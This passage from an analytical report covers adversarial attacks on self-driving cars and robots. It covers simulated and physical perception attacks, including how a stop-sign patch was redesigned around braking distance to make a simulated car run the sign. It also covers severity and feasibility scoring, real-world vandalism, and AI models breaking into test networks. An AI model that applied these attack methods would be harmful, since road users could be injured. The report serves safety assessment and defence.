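| Interfuser | None | 74.2% | 0 | 74.2 |
| Interfuser | Blur, every frame | 9.2% | 2 | 1.5 |
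| Interfuser | Blur, every 11th frame | 100% | 0 | 70 |

The widely quoted fall of up to 99% comes from blurring every frame. Eleven collisions in about 730 metres is a catastrophic result, but the percentage is hard to interpret because the penalties multiply and the score combines danger with delay. Ten collisions with vehicles are enough to cut a perfect score by 99.4%. With strong stripes on every frame, Transfuser got stuck after about three metres, and its score fell by 99.7% even though it committed no violation.

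Interfuser has a separate safety controller, which made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time even without an attack. In three of the nine tests with stripes, it scored a perfect 100, higher than its score without an attack. Sahu and colleagues give one result for each setting, all on the same 1,130-metre route, and the simulator has some randomness, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

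### Why both results can be true

The commercial tests and the simulation differ most in what the attacker could access. In the simulation, the attacker corrupted the images from all the cameras, in some runs at every frame. Sahu and colleagues made those changes in software, so they didn't test whether anyone could blur a moving car's cameras from outside. A sticker affects one sign for a few seconds, and it has to work once printed, in sunlight, and against an unfamiliar commercial model.

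The studies also measured different outcomes. The rooftop team counted signs missing from a dashboard, while the simulation recorded every collision and traffic violation along a route. The same car could therefore be unaffected by nearly every printed sticker and still crash if somebody corrupted its cameras. *AD2* is evidence of what happens once an attack on the cameras succeeds, and the commercial tests are evidence of how often one kind of attack succeeds. Multiplying the 6.67% by the damage in *AD2* would be a mistake, because the two figures describe different attacks.

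### Errors that mislead a reviewer

An attack that fools a detector in most video frames may still not endanger anyone on the road. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs that carried published attacks, then fed the measured error rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The best attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They worked mostly at long range. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, and with one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car recognised the sign in time. A reviewer should ask for the success rate just before the last point at which the car could stop.

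A test that leaves out emergency braking can overstate the danger of an attack. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated OpenPilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. They falsified its estimates by amounts that adversarial patches had caused in earlier work. Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. Emergency braking that used an independent sensor prevented every accident in the runs with a false distance, but braking that relied on the falsified data prevented only 19% of the accidents. A test's result can therefore depend almost entirely on which braking system it includes.

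The team also tested OpenPilot without any attack, and it crashed in 10 of the 20 runs in which the car ahead stopped suddenly. Without that baseline, a tester could blame an attack for crashes that would have happened anyway.

Testing a machine only against weak attacks makes it look safer than it is. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several attacks on the model that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.3 metres on average, while an optimised attack shifted it by 34 metres. A developer who had tried only noise could have concluded that the model was robust. But the optimised method was weaker than noise against a stop-sign detector, which still found 89% of the signs under the optimised attack and 63% under noise.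 No single attack is strongest for every task, so a credible test includes several.

A defence also looks stronger than it is when the test assumes a weak attacker. *AD2* presents a detector of attacked images that classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, Sahu and colleagues had trained it on the same three kinds of attack as in the test, and they assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector.

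The last error is to treat a failed attack as proof of safety. After the published stop-sign attacks had failed in simulation, Wang and colleagues redesigned them around the car's braking distance. They optimised the patterns only for distances between the farthest point where the camera could detect the sign and the last point where the car could still stop. They also weighted each apparent size of the sign by how often it would occur during the approach, whereas earlier attackers had weighted all sizes equally. At a steady speed, a sign appears $s$ pixels wide with a frequency proportional to $1/s^2$, because it is far away and small for most of the approach. Once redesigned, the attack that had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames made the simulated car run the stop sign in all ten trials at 25 mph.

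Too few runs can also miss an attack that works. An attack that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight, and the rooftop team ran each combination only three times. The team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change. Even 30 failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%, and the result would apply only to that pattern and that version of the car's software.

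## Rating severity when lives are at stake

Once a test has shown that an attack changes what a machine does, an assessor has to rate the attack's severity, which is how much harm it could do if it succeeds, regardless of how likely the attack is. Carmakers, software-security teams, armed forces and medical-device makers use different severity scales, so the same crash can get a different rating on each.

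### The scales in use

ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electronics, has four injury classes. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate ones, and S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive. S3 covers deaths and injuries that the victim may not survive. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center, a US government research institute, describes one way to choose between them using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 0 to 6. A crash belongs in S1 if the chance of any injury is more than 10%, in S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or above is more than 10%, and in S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury is more than 10%, so a crash that most people would survive can be S3.

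The rater then adds two more judgements. Exposure, from E0 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, describes whether the people involved could still avoid the harm, and C3 means that they probably couldn't. A table turns the three classes into a safety level, from A to D, which determines how strict the engineering requirements are. For classes of 1 and above, the table gives the same result as adding up the numbers:

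$$S+E+C=\;10\to D,\quad 9\to C,\quad 8\to B,\quad 7\to A,\quad \le 6\to \text{no safety level.}$$

A fault that could kill (S3) but matters only in uncommon situations (E2), where drivers could easily cope (C1), scores 6 in total and needs only ordinary quality management. Volpe points out that a low overall rating doesn't make such a hazard any less severe. The exposure score (E) can be badly misleading for an attack, because it reflects how often the situation arises in ordinary driving, and an attacker can wait for it.

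ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for car cybersecurity, deals with deliberate attacks. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), assessors rate the consequences for road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Each rating is severe, major, moderate or negligible, and the safety rating has to follow ISO 26262, so "severe" corresponds to S3. Companies then combine the ratings into one, usually by taking the highest, according to the software company itemis. Under that rule, a ruinous theft and a fatal crash can get the same overall rating, so a reviewer should ask for the safety rating on its own.

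Software-security teams score flaws from 0 to 10 using the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS, 2023) from FIRST, an association of security response teams. In version 4, a supplier may choose to state whether a flaw affects human safety, but this doesn't change the score. Only the organisation that uses the product can raise the score for safety, and it should do so if an injury is predictable. The score that a robot maker publishes may therefore leave out injuries to people.

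CVSS uses four classes from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to define what counts as an injury. "Negligible" means minor injuries at worst, "marginal" means major injuries to one or more people, "critical" means one death, and "catastrophic" means more than one. The CVSS safety value applies to anything rated "marginal" or worse.

The US military's system-safety standard is MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes, a defence procurement website, dates the version it lists to September 2023. The standard's top severity class, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of more than $10 million. An attack that destroys a drone worth more than $10 million without hurting anyone can therefore get the same rating as one that kills somebody.

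The FDA, the US regulator, suggests five levels of patient harm for medical devices, which include surgical robots. The levels run from "negligible" (inconvenience or temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (the patient dies). The manufacturer combines the level of harm with how easily someone could exploit a security flaw to decide whether the risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled". This 2016 guidance covers devices already in use. The FDA last revised its separate guidance for devices awaiting approval in February 2026, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

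The scales use the same words for different outcomes:

| Outcome | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508, as used in CVSS | MIL-STD-882E | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening injury, probably survived, with lasting partial disability | S2 | Marginal | Critical | Critical |
| One death | S3 | Critical | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| A hundred deaths | S3 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

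A "critical" outcome is a death on one scale and a non-fatal injury on two others, so an assessor who doesn't check which scale a supplier used can mistake a fatal outcome for a non-fatal one, or the reverse.

### How impact speed changes the risk of death

For a pedestrian, the class depends mainly on how fast the car is going when it hits. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), estimated that the average risk of death reaches 10% at 23 mph (37 km/h), 25% at 32 mph, 50% at 42 mph, 75% at 50 mph and 90% at 58 mph. A simple curve comes within three mph of all five points:

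$$p(v)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.116\,(v-42)}},$$

where $v$ is the impact speed in mph. If the risk of death stands in for the risk of a grade 5 or 6 injury, an impact moves into S3 at about 23 mph.

Now suppose that a car is travelling at speed $v_0$ and would normally begin to brake at exactly the point that lets it stop in front of the pedestrian. An attack on its perception delays the braking by $\tau$ seconds. The car covers an extra distance $v_0\tau$ at full speed, and hits the pedestrian at

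$$v=\sqrt{2\,a\,v_0\,\tau},$$

where $a$ is the braking deceleration. The impact speed can't exceed $v_0$, which it reaches if the car doesn't brake at all. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, these are the results for two starting speeds:

| Delay in braking | From 30 mph: impact speed | From 30 mph: risk of death | From 45 mph: impact speed | From 45 mph: risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
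| None | 0 mph | 0% | 0 mph | 0% |
| 0.25 seconds | 14 mph | 4% | 17 mph | 5% |
| 0.5 seconds | 20 mph | 7% | 25 mph | 12% |
| 1 second | 28 mph | 17% | 35 mph | 30% |
| No braking | 30 mph | 20% | 45 mph | 59% |

An attack can be dangerous even if it hides a pedestrian for only part of a car's approach. The impact speed grows with the square root of the braking delay, so the first fraction of a second adds the most. From 30 mph, a half-second delay is enough to turn a safe stop into a 20 mph impact.

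The calculation assumes that the car had no distance to spare. If it would normally have stopped five metres short of the pedestrian, the first 0.37 seconds of delay at 30 mph would do no harm. Tefft's curve is also limited because it comes from American crashes in the 1990s and averages over people of different ages. He found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph, so the figure for an attack near a care home should be higher than the one in the table.

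The curve is no use for a robot arm, because an arm holding a knife can kill at walking pace. The assessor needs to know what the arm can pick up, how hard it can push and which parts of a person's body it can reach.

### Rating three attacks

A sticker might hide a stop sign on a residential street from a driverless car doing 25 mph. Typically, the car crosses an empty junction or brakes for a pedestrian it can still see, and nobody is hurt. In a reasonable worst case, somebody steps out from behind a parked van and the car hits them at 25 mph. The curve gives a 12% risk of death at that speed, which is just enough for S3. At 20 mph the risk is 7%, which would be S2, so a small difference in speed changes the class.

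The second attack makes a car on a motorway brake for an obstacle that isn't there. Suppose that the car is doing 70 mph and slows at 6 metres per second squared. The driver behind follows one second back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide at a closing speed of 6 × 1.5 = 9 metres per second, or 20 mph. The struck car's speed changes by

$$\Delta v=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,u,$$

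where $u$ is the closing speed, $m_1$ is the mass of the struck car and $m_2$ is the mass of the vehicle behind. If they weigh the same, the change is 10 mph, which people in seat belts will usually survive with light injuries, so S1 is a fair rating for the typical case. But a 40-tonne lorry that hits a stopped two-tonne car at 56 mph without braking changes the car's speed by 53 mph and could easily kill everyone inside.

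The third attack sends the same false braking command to a fleet of 1,000 cars. Suppose that 200 of them are on fast roads at that moment, and that each of those has a 2% chance of a fatal crash. The 2% is an assumption, chosen to show how the numbers grow. The attack would cause four fatal crashes on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%.$$

For a single car, a death is an unlucky outcome of this attack. For the fleet, it is the expected one.

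| Attack | ISO 26262, typical case | ISO 26262, reasonable worst case | IEC 61508, reasonable worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stop sign, residential street | S0 | S3 | Critical |
| False braking, one car on a motorway | S1 | S3 | Catastrophic |
| False braking command to a fleet | S3 | S3 | Catastrophic |

ISO 26262 gives the worst case of all three attacks the same severity rating. IEC 61508 rates the attack that hides a stop sign one class below the others, because a car that runs a stop sign at 25 mph will seldom kill more than one person. Neither scale distinguishes one crushed car from several fatal crashes across a city.

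The ratings for the two single-car attacks are debatable. A rater could argue that the hidden sign is catastrophic too, because a minibus might be crossing the junction. Volpe's analysis of ordinary hydraulic brakes covered 201 driving scenarios and gave both false braking and missing braking level D, the strictest rating, which supports treating the two as equally serious.

### One death and a hundred deaths

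On most of these scales, a single death already puts an attack in the top class. IEC 61508 has a class for multiple deaths, but it doesn't distinguish between two and two hundred. CVSS borrows the IEC 61508 classes, but its value "present" covers the marginal, critical and catastrophic ones, so a badly broken leg and many deaths get the same entry, as shown in *Safety*, published by CERT/CC, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC also publishes *Safety Impact*, a graded alternative based on IEC 61508, which would suit a fleet better.

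FIRST acknowledges that the scoring system leaves out factors an organisation may have to consider separately, including threats to life or property and the number of customers affected.

The US Naval Safety Command's accident classes have an odd version of the same ceiling. Three people in hospital are enough for Class B, though one or two with less lasting injuries might not be. One death is enough for Class A, the highest, so further deaths don't change the rating, even though the number of people injured can.

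The ceiling is defensible because engineers developed these scales largely to decide how carefully to design a product, and a brake that could kill one person already deserves the strictest treatment. A separate class for a hundred deaths might suggest that a single death calls for less care.

The defence works for designing a brake but not for deciding how to run a fleet. Suppose the operator of the 1,000 cars splits its network so that an intruder can reach only 100 of them at once. The expected number of fatal crashes falls from 4 to 0.4, yet the attack remains S3 in ISO 26262 and catastrophic in MIL-STD-882E. An operator who relied on the class alone would see no benefit in splitting the network.

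An assessor can fix this without a new scale by recording, beside the class, how many machines one attack can reach and how many people it would be expected to kill. A separate question, about how much risk to accept, is whether society should regard one accident that kills a hundred people as worse than a hundred accidents that kill one person each.

### Worst case or typical case

The ratings above depend heavily on which case the rater chooses. The hidden stop sign's rating moves from the bottom of the ISO 26262 scale to the top depending on that choice. Published methods tend to favor the worst case. ISO 26262 assigns a hazard the highest safety level it receives in any driving scenario. CVSS uses a "reasonable worst-case" impact, which FIRST limits to a final outcome that analysts are confident an attacker can achieve.

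Attackers can choose when to strike, which is a reason to rate an attack by its worst outcome. But a rater who always does this will put nearly every attack on a car in S3 and won't be able to tell which problem to fix first.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the rater separates what the attacker controls from what is left to chance. In symbols, a sensible measure of severity is

$$\max_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\mid a}\big[L(a,x)\big].$$

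Here $a$ is everything the attacker can choose, $A$ is the set of choices the threat model allows, $x$ is everything else and $L$ is the resulting harm. The rater takes the worst case over the attacker's choices and the average over the rest. A prankster can pick a junction beside a school at half past eight, so the rating should assume that junction and that hour. But the prankster can't control when a child steps into the road, so the rating should average over that. An intruder in a fleet's control server can choose rush hour and reach every car at once, so the harm depends much less on chance.

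An average can still hide a rare disaster, such as a false braking command affecting a coach full of passengers. It is safer to report the average together with a bad but plausible outcome, and to explain how each was derived.

### Whether a missing driver means no control

A driver who can take the wheel makes many faults survivable, and the controllability class accounts for that. Volpe found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Volpe assigned these cars C3, the worst class, because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals and no rule required a backup system that could take over.

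An attentive driver can lower the rating considerably. When a lane-centring system cuts out unexpectedly, Volpe rates the hazard level B if an attentive driver is at the wheel and level D if the car is driverless. But when the system steers the car out of its lane, the rating is level D either way, since even an attentive driver may not react in time.

The standard's definition of controllability covers the timely reactions of anyone involved, including drivers, passengers and people near the car, possibly with outside support. On that reading, a driverless car can still count as controllable, because a pedestrian may jump back, the driver behind may swerve, or a passenger may have a stop button.

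Such reactions are a weak reason for a better rating. The passenger may be asleep or looking at a phone, and the pedestrian expects the car to stop. Even people whose job is to supervise the car react slowly. In simulator studies that Volpe cites, drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving. The car that starts at 30 mph with just enough room to stop would hit at 25 mph if braking began 0.8 seconds late, and wouldn't brake at all before the impact if the delay were 1.5 seconds. Volpe therefore gave the lane-centring failure level D for an inattentive driver too.

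C3 is the right starting rating for a driverless machine. A developer may have good grounds for a better rating, such as a separate emergency brake with its own sensor, as in the OpenPilot simulations by Chen and colleagues. But the developer should have to show that the brake still works during the attack under review. If the same intruder could switch the brake off, it should not improve the rating.

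### People who never agreed to the risk

A robotaxi can injure pedestrians and other drivers who, unlike its passenger, did not choose to ride in it. Severity scales differ in whether they count such people. The ISO 26262 definition of severity covers harm to one or more individuals and does not distinguish between people inside and outside the car. The levels in the FDA guidance cover only patients. If a hijacked surgical robot struck a nurse, the injury would fall outside the guidance's definition of patient harm, although its general definition of harm covers anyone.

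A severity rating can be far too low if it leaves out bystanders. When a car runs a hidden stop sign at 25 mph and hits a pedestrian, its own passengers will probably be unhurt. A scale that counted only passengers would rate this attack S0 or S1 instead of S3.

The clearest way to rate severity is to count every injury equally, record separately how many victims would be bystanders, and leave the question of whether victims consented to the risk to whoever decides if it is acceptable. Some would go further and give bystanders extra weight, since they didn't consent and may gain nothing from the service. But a broken spine is equally bad for a passenger and a pedestrian, and the pedestrian may also benefit from the service if the cars hit fewer people overall. A passenger's consent also means little if the company has never explained what an attack could do.

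Some bystanders are far from the machine, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled fleet. FIRST's safety value applies to someone who can be "predictably injured". It should apply here because a gridlocked city will predictably have such a patient, even though nobody can predict which patient it will be.

### Whether severity should ignore likelihood

Several of these ratings also factor in how likely the harm is. The CVSS score combines the damage with the ease of the attack, yet the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels the resulting bands as severity, with 9.0 and above called "critical". A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a customer database can reach that band. One that lets a person with a cable switch off a robot's collision detection can score lower because the attacker needs physical access to the robot, even though this is the flaw that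 could seriously injure or kill someone.

Other standards deliberately leave out likelihood, at least for software. The aviation guidance DO-178C grades software only by how bad the effects of its failure could be, since nobody can calculate a failure rate for a programming error as they can for a worn part. For the same reason, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with how much control the software has over the machine. A model that drives a car on its own would rank near the top by that measure.

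A severity rating should include the chance that a successful attack injures someone, as in the 10% thresholds of ISO 26262 and the curve for pedestrians. A rating without any likelihood in it could make every moving machine look equally deadly. The chance that anybody attempts the attack and succeeds should be left out, because the next step combines severity with attack feasibility. An assessor who lowers the severity because an attack seems unlikely will count that guess twice.

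## Estimating how likely an attack is

Past rates are a less reliable guide to attacks than to mechanical failures, because attackers choose when to strike. Engineers can measure how often brake hoses burst, and next year's hoses will burst at about the same rate.

Attackers also repeat attacks that work. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has egged Waymo's cars at least 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. Because these incidents are attributed to one person, the rate could fall to zero if he stops, or multiply if others copy him.

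Attackers also react to defences, so a company that fixes one weakness may only push them to the next easiest one. They look for the path of least effort and "don't roll dice", as itemis' *Attack Feasibility* puts it. The car industry therefore rates the effort an attack takes instead of its probability.

### Scoring the effort

Attack feasibility is how easily an attacker could carry out an attack. ISO/SAE 21434 rates it from very low to high and combines it with the severity to give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard doesn't prescribe a method, but it offers three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare. The most detailed one adds up points for five things the attacker needs:

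| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

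A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The next table scores two attacks: a sticker that hides a stop sign from a production car, and the remote takeover of the Jeep Cherokee. It scores each attack once for its developers and once for someone who copies it after publication. The scores are estimates, and another assessor could defend different ones.

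| Factor | Sticker, developer | Sticker, follower | Jeep, developers | Jeep, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 1 | 31 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | Very low | High |

The method gives its lowest rating to the original Jeep attack, despite the attack's reach. In the standard's example matrix, that rating produces a risk value of only 2, even if the harm is severe. For someone repeating the attack on the same car, the value would be 5, solely because of what has since become public.

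Small differences in judgement can also change the rating substantially. The sticker attack scores 24 points if the developer needs between one and six months. If four weeks are enough, the points for time drop from 17 to 4 and the total drops to 11, which changes the rating from low to high. One hardware attack that Breier and Hou scored could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who carried it out and whether someone had already published the method. They also cite critics within the industry who report that the points give inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the access factor very differently.

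Published scores show the same sensitivity. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) gave the 2018 stop-sign stickers a low feasibility rating. It counted 11 points for needing full knowledge of the model, 8 for needing a team of experts and 1 for needing to be within ten metres, and left out time. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) found that the feasibility of a software attack on lane keeping rose from low to high, a difference of 13 points, if the attacker didn't need confidential design data.

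A simpler method in the standard rates attacks only by how the attacker reaches the target. Attacks over a network rate high, and attacks that need physical contact rate very low. This method would have rated the Jeep attack high from the start, but it doesn't clearly cover a sticker, because the attacker touches neither the car nor its network.

Breier and Hou recommend scoring hardware attacks for a follower, who reuses an existing method, unless evidence shows that each attacker has to start from scratch. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so a method has plenty of time to spread. The same reasoning applies to signs and software. But the points measure what an attempt requires, not its chance of success. The follower's single point for the sticker holds only if the published pattern works on the car in question, and most of the patterns that Wang and colleagues tried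 on commercial cars failed.

Breier and Hou also treat an attack as irrelevant if another is no harder on any of the five factors and does at least as much harm. Unbolting the stop sign makes the sticker attack irrelevant, or nearly so, because it is about as easy as putting up a ready-made sticker and also endangers human drivers. A sticker therefore adds little danger to a junction where anyone with a spanner can remove the sign. But someone may report a missing sign to the council, while a sticker could stay up for weeks.

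### What has happened outside laboratories

None of these methods includes motive, so an assessor also has to look at what people do. Most known attacks on robotaxis have needed no technical skill. In the summer of 2023, activists protesting against the spread of robotaxis in San Francisco discovered that putting a traffic cone on a car's bonnet made it stop until somebody took the cone off. Like the attacks in research papers, the cone worked by changing what the car decided to do, but the activists didn't need a model, optimisation or a printer.

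Stepping into the road is even easier. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hid behind a pole and repeatedly jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped each time, as its designers intended, and a Jeep driver stuck behind it changed lanes to pass. The remaining danger was mainly to the man and the traffic behind the car.

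Others attack the vehicle itself. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked Waymo's test cars at least two dozen times in the two years after trials began in 2017, throwing rocks, threatening the occupants and trying to run cars off the road. Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 over an alleged attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The same month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another case of vandalism that left a passenger helpless and "in grave danger". A human driver might have driven away, but a car that reliably stops for people lets a stranger trap its passenger, which is all the kidnapper in the earlier threat model needs.

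Interference with satellite signals usually has a military motive. Armed forces jam or falsify the signals to disrupt the navigation of drones and missiles, which also affects civilian receivers within range. In 2024 the airline Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month after interference prevented two of its aircraft from landing there. A delivery drone or driverless car in such an area could lose its position even though nobody had targeted it. A threat model that lists only people who want to harm the machine would leave out this risk.

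As of 5 December 2026, the incidents described here since July include a passenger in danger and a driver held up in traffic, but no confirmed injury from an attack on a machine's sensors, instructions or software. These cases alone don't establish that no such injury has ever happened. A crash caused by a sticker would look like an ordinary perception failure once someone had peeled the sticker off, and a software intrusion may leave almost no trace.

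### Attacks on human operators

People have interfered with human drivers and pilots for much longer, and this record gives some idea of motive and frequency.

On 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping, and a lorry hit their car and killed them. The stop sign was lying by the road. Police charged three people aged 19 and 20, who admitted stealing other road signs but denied touching this one. The Spokesman-Review reported that one of them said they had taken the signs "for a rush". A jury convicted all three of manslaughter in 1997, and the judge sentenced each to 15 years, although he didn't believe they had meant to kill anyone.

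In February 2001 Florida's District Court of Appeal overturned the convictions and ordered a new trial because of the prosecutor's closing remarks, calling the case "extremely close" (*Baillie v. State*, 2001). Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges that May. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a driver saw a lorry reversing towards the sign on the day before the crash, and found the sign on the ground when he came back from lunch. Other witnesses said it had been down for days.

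The Florida deaths show that a missing sign can kill. Nobody ever established who or what brought the sign down, so an assessor shouldn't count them as deaths from an attack, although people often cite them as the consequence of a prank. The defendants admitted to taking about 20 other signs, which they did for excitement and with no victim in mind, and those thefts are better evidence about motive.

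Attacks with lasers are far easier to count, because pilots report them. A laser pointed at a cockpit can dazzle the pilot during landing. *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026), from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives 10,994 reports for 2025, about 30 a day. That was 14% fewer than in 2024 and down from a record 13,304 in 2023, according to AVweb's *FAA*. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

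Injuries are much rarer than strikes. When the FAA published its count in 2025, pilots had reported 328 eye injuries since 2010. By February 2026, the total was 337. The nine additional injuries suggest roughly one reported injury for every 1,200 strikes.

These figures show that thousands of people a year endanger strangers, with little to gain and at the risk of prison, when the tool is cheap and they are unlikely to be caught. This undermines the argument that hardly anyone would bother to attack a robotaxi. The rate also changes over time. Prenaveau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Annual Reported Laser Strikes per Aircraft Operations*, found that strikes rose between 2010 and 2024 even after adjusting for the number of flights. A forecast based on the 2010 rate would have been too low for more than a decade.

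A laser pointer works immediately and can be used from a back garden, so its record of misuse is a fair guide to similarly easy attacks, such as using cones or eggs or jumping into the road. It is much less useful for estimating how often people will fire timed pulses at a moving car's lidar, which takes rare skills and expensive equipment. It also doesn't help with fleet-wide attacks, because a pointer can't dazzle pilots across the country at the same time.

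### The rule of three

For attacks that have never been seen, people often fall back on a statistical shortcut. If an event has a fixed probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^N$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

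Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million driverless miles and add about 4 million a week. If none of those miles included a fatal attack, the rule would put the rate at no more than one per 90 million miles. Even if the rule applies, this bound still allows about two fatal attacks a year at the current mileage.

A clean driving record mostly can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. If no one knew a working attack during the first 270 million miles and somebody then published one, each later mile would carry some new probability $q$ of an attack. The record before publication would have been clean whatever the value of $q$, so it contains no information about $q$.

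What the record can limit is how often somebody discovers a working attack, and for that the trials are years, not miles. Suppose that a fleet has run for six years without such a discovery. The exact formula gives

$$1-0.05^{1/6}\approx 39\%,$$

so the chance of a discovery in any one year could be as high as 39%. (The shortcut would give 50%, because it is too rough for so few trials.) One discovery could then affect every car with the same software. The 270 million miles have shrunk to six trials, and even those six overstate the evidence if the company has replaced the software several times.

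The rule works for a fixed attack against a fixed version of a machine. If a tester tries the same sticker 300 times under the same conditions and it fails every time, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. But an attacker who sees a sticker fail will change it, as Wang and colleagues did with their simulated stop-sign attack, and the tester can't use the old pattern's 300 failures to estimate the new one's success rate.

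Attacks that anybody can carry out happen often enough that an assessor can still use recent counts to estimate how likely they are. For attacks that require skill, it makes more sense to ask what would have to change for them to become easy.

### How AI changes the cost

In 2019 Miller was disappointed that only one other group seemed to have produced work like the Jeep research, though he acknowledged that the field was hard to enter. AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws make entry easier.

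In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working unaided with their safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network. AI has also become good at finding the software flaws that such intrusions rely on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models, searching a body of code without hints, found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. They also found more than a hundred new bugs in part of Linux, the operating system on which many robots run.

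The points system can illustrate, though not measure, how much this could matter. If an AI system let one proficient person do in a month what took the Jeep's attackers more than six months, the score would fall from 31 to 11, and the rating would rise from very low to high. The laser figures suggest that plenty of people would misuse a cheap tool, so the small number of known software attacks may be due more to lack of skill than lack of motive. If so, the past frequency of software attacks is an especially bad guide to their frequency in the coming years.

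Defenders can use the same systems and have the advantage of owning the source code. But a flaw stays open until the manufacturer fixes it and the machine installs the fix. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, 90% of the flaws in AI software had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with about half of those specific to robots. Making flaws easier to find will help a robot's owner less if the manufacturer is slow to respond.

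Tests on simulated networks are limited evidence about attacks on vehicles and robots. A model that can break into a simulated company network may not be able to get from a car's entertainment unit to its brakes. Miller thinks he and Valasek would have got no further than the entertainment unit if the chip between it and the driving controls had checked the software they loaded onto the chip. The simulations also can't show whether a false command would work on a moving vehicle or whether a separate emergency brake would override it. To find out, an attacker has to buy a car or robot to practise on and may wreck it, and AI hardly reduces that cost.

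The evidence transfers much better to the computers behind a fleet, because its update and remote-assistance servers run on a company's network.

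## Reducing the risk before deployment

A builder who has rated an attack can make it less likely to work, or limit the damage when it does. Starting with the model makes sense because retraining it needs no new hardware. Measures outside the model usually cost more, but they can still protect people after an attack on the model has succeeded.

### Training on attacked inputs

The simplest measure is to add attacked images, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. In symbols, the builder solves

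$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct answer and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model $f_\theta$. The inner step searches a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes to the image for the one that causes the largest error $\ell$. The outer step adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that error. The model learns to resist the changes in $\Delta$, but it may still fail on changes outside it.

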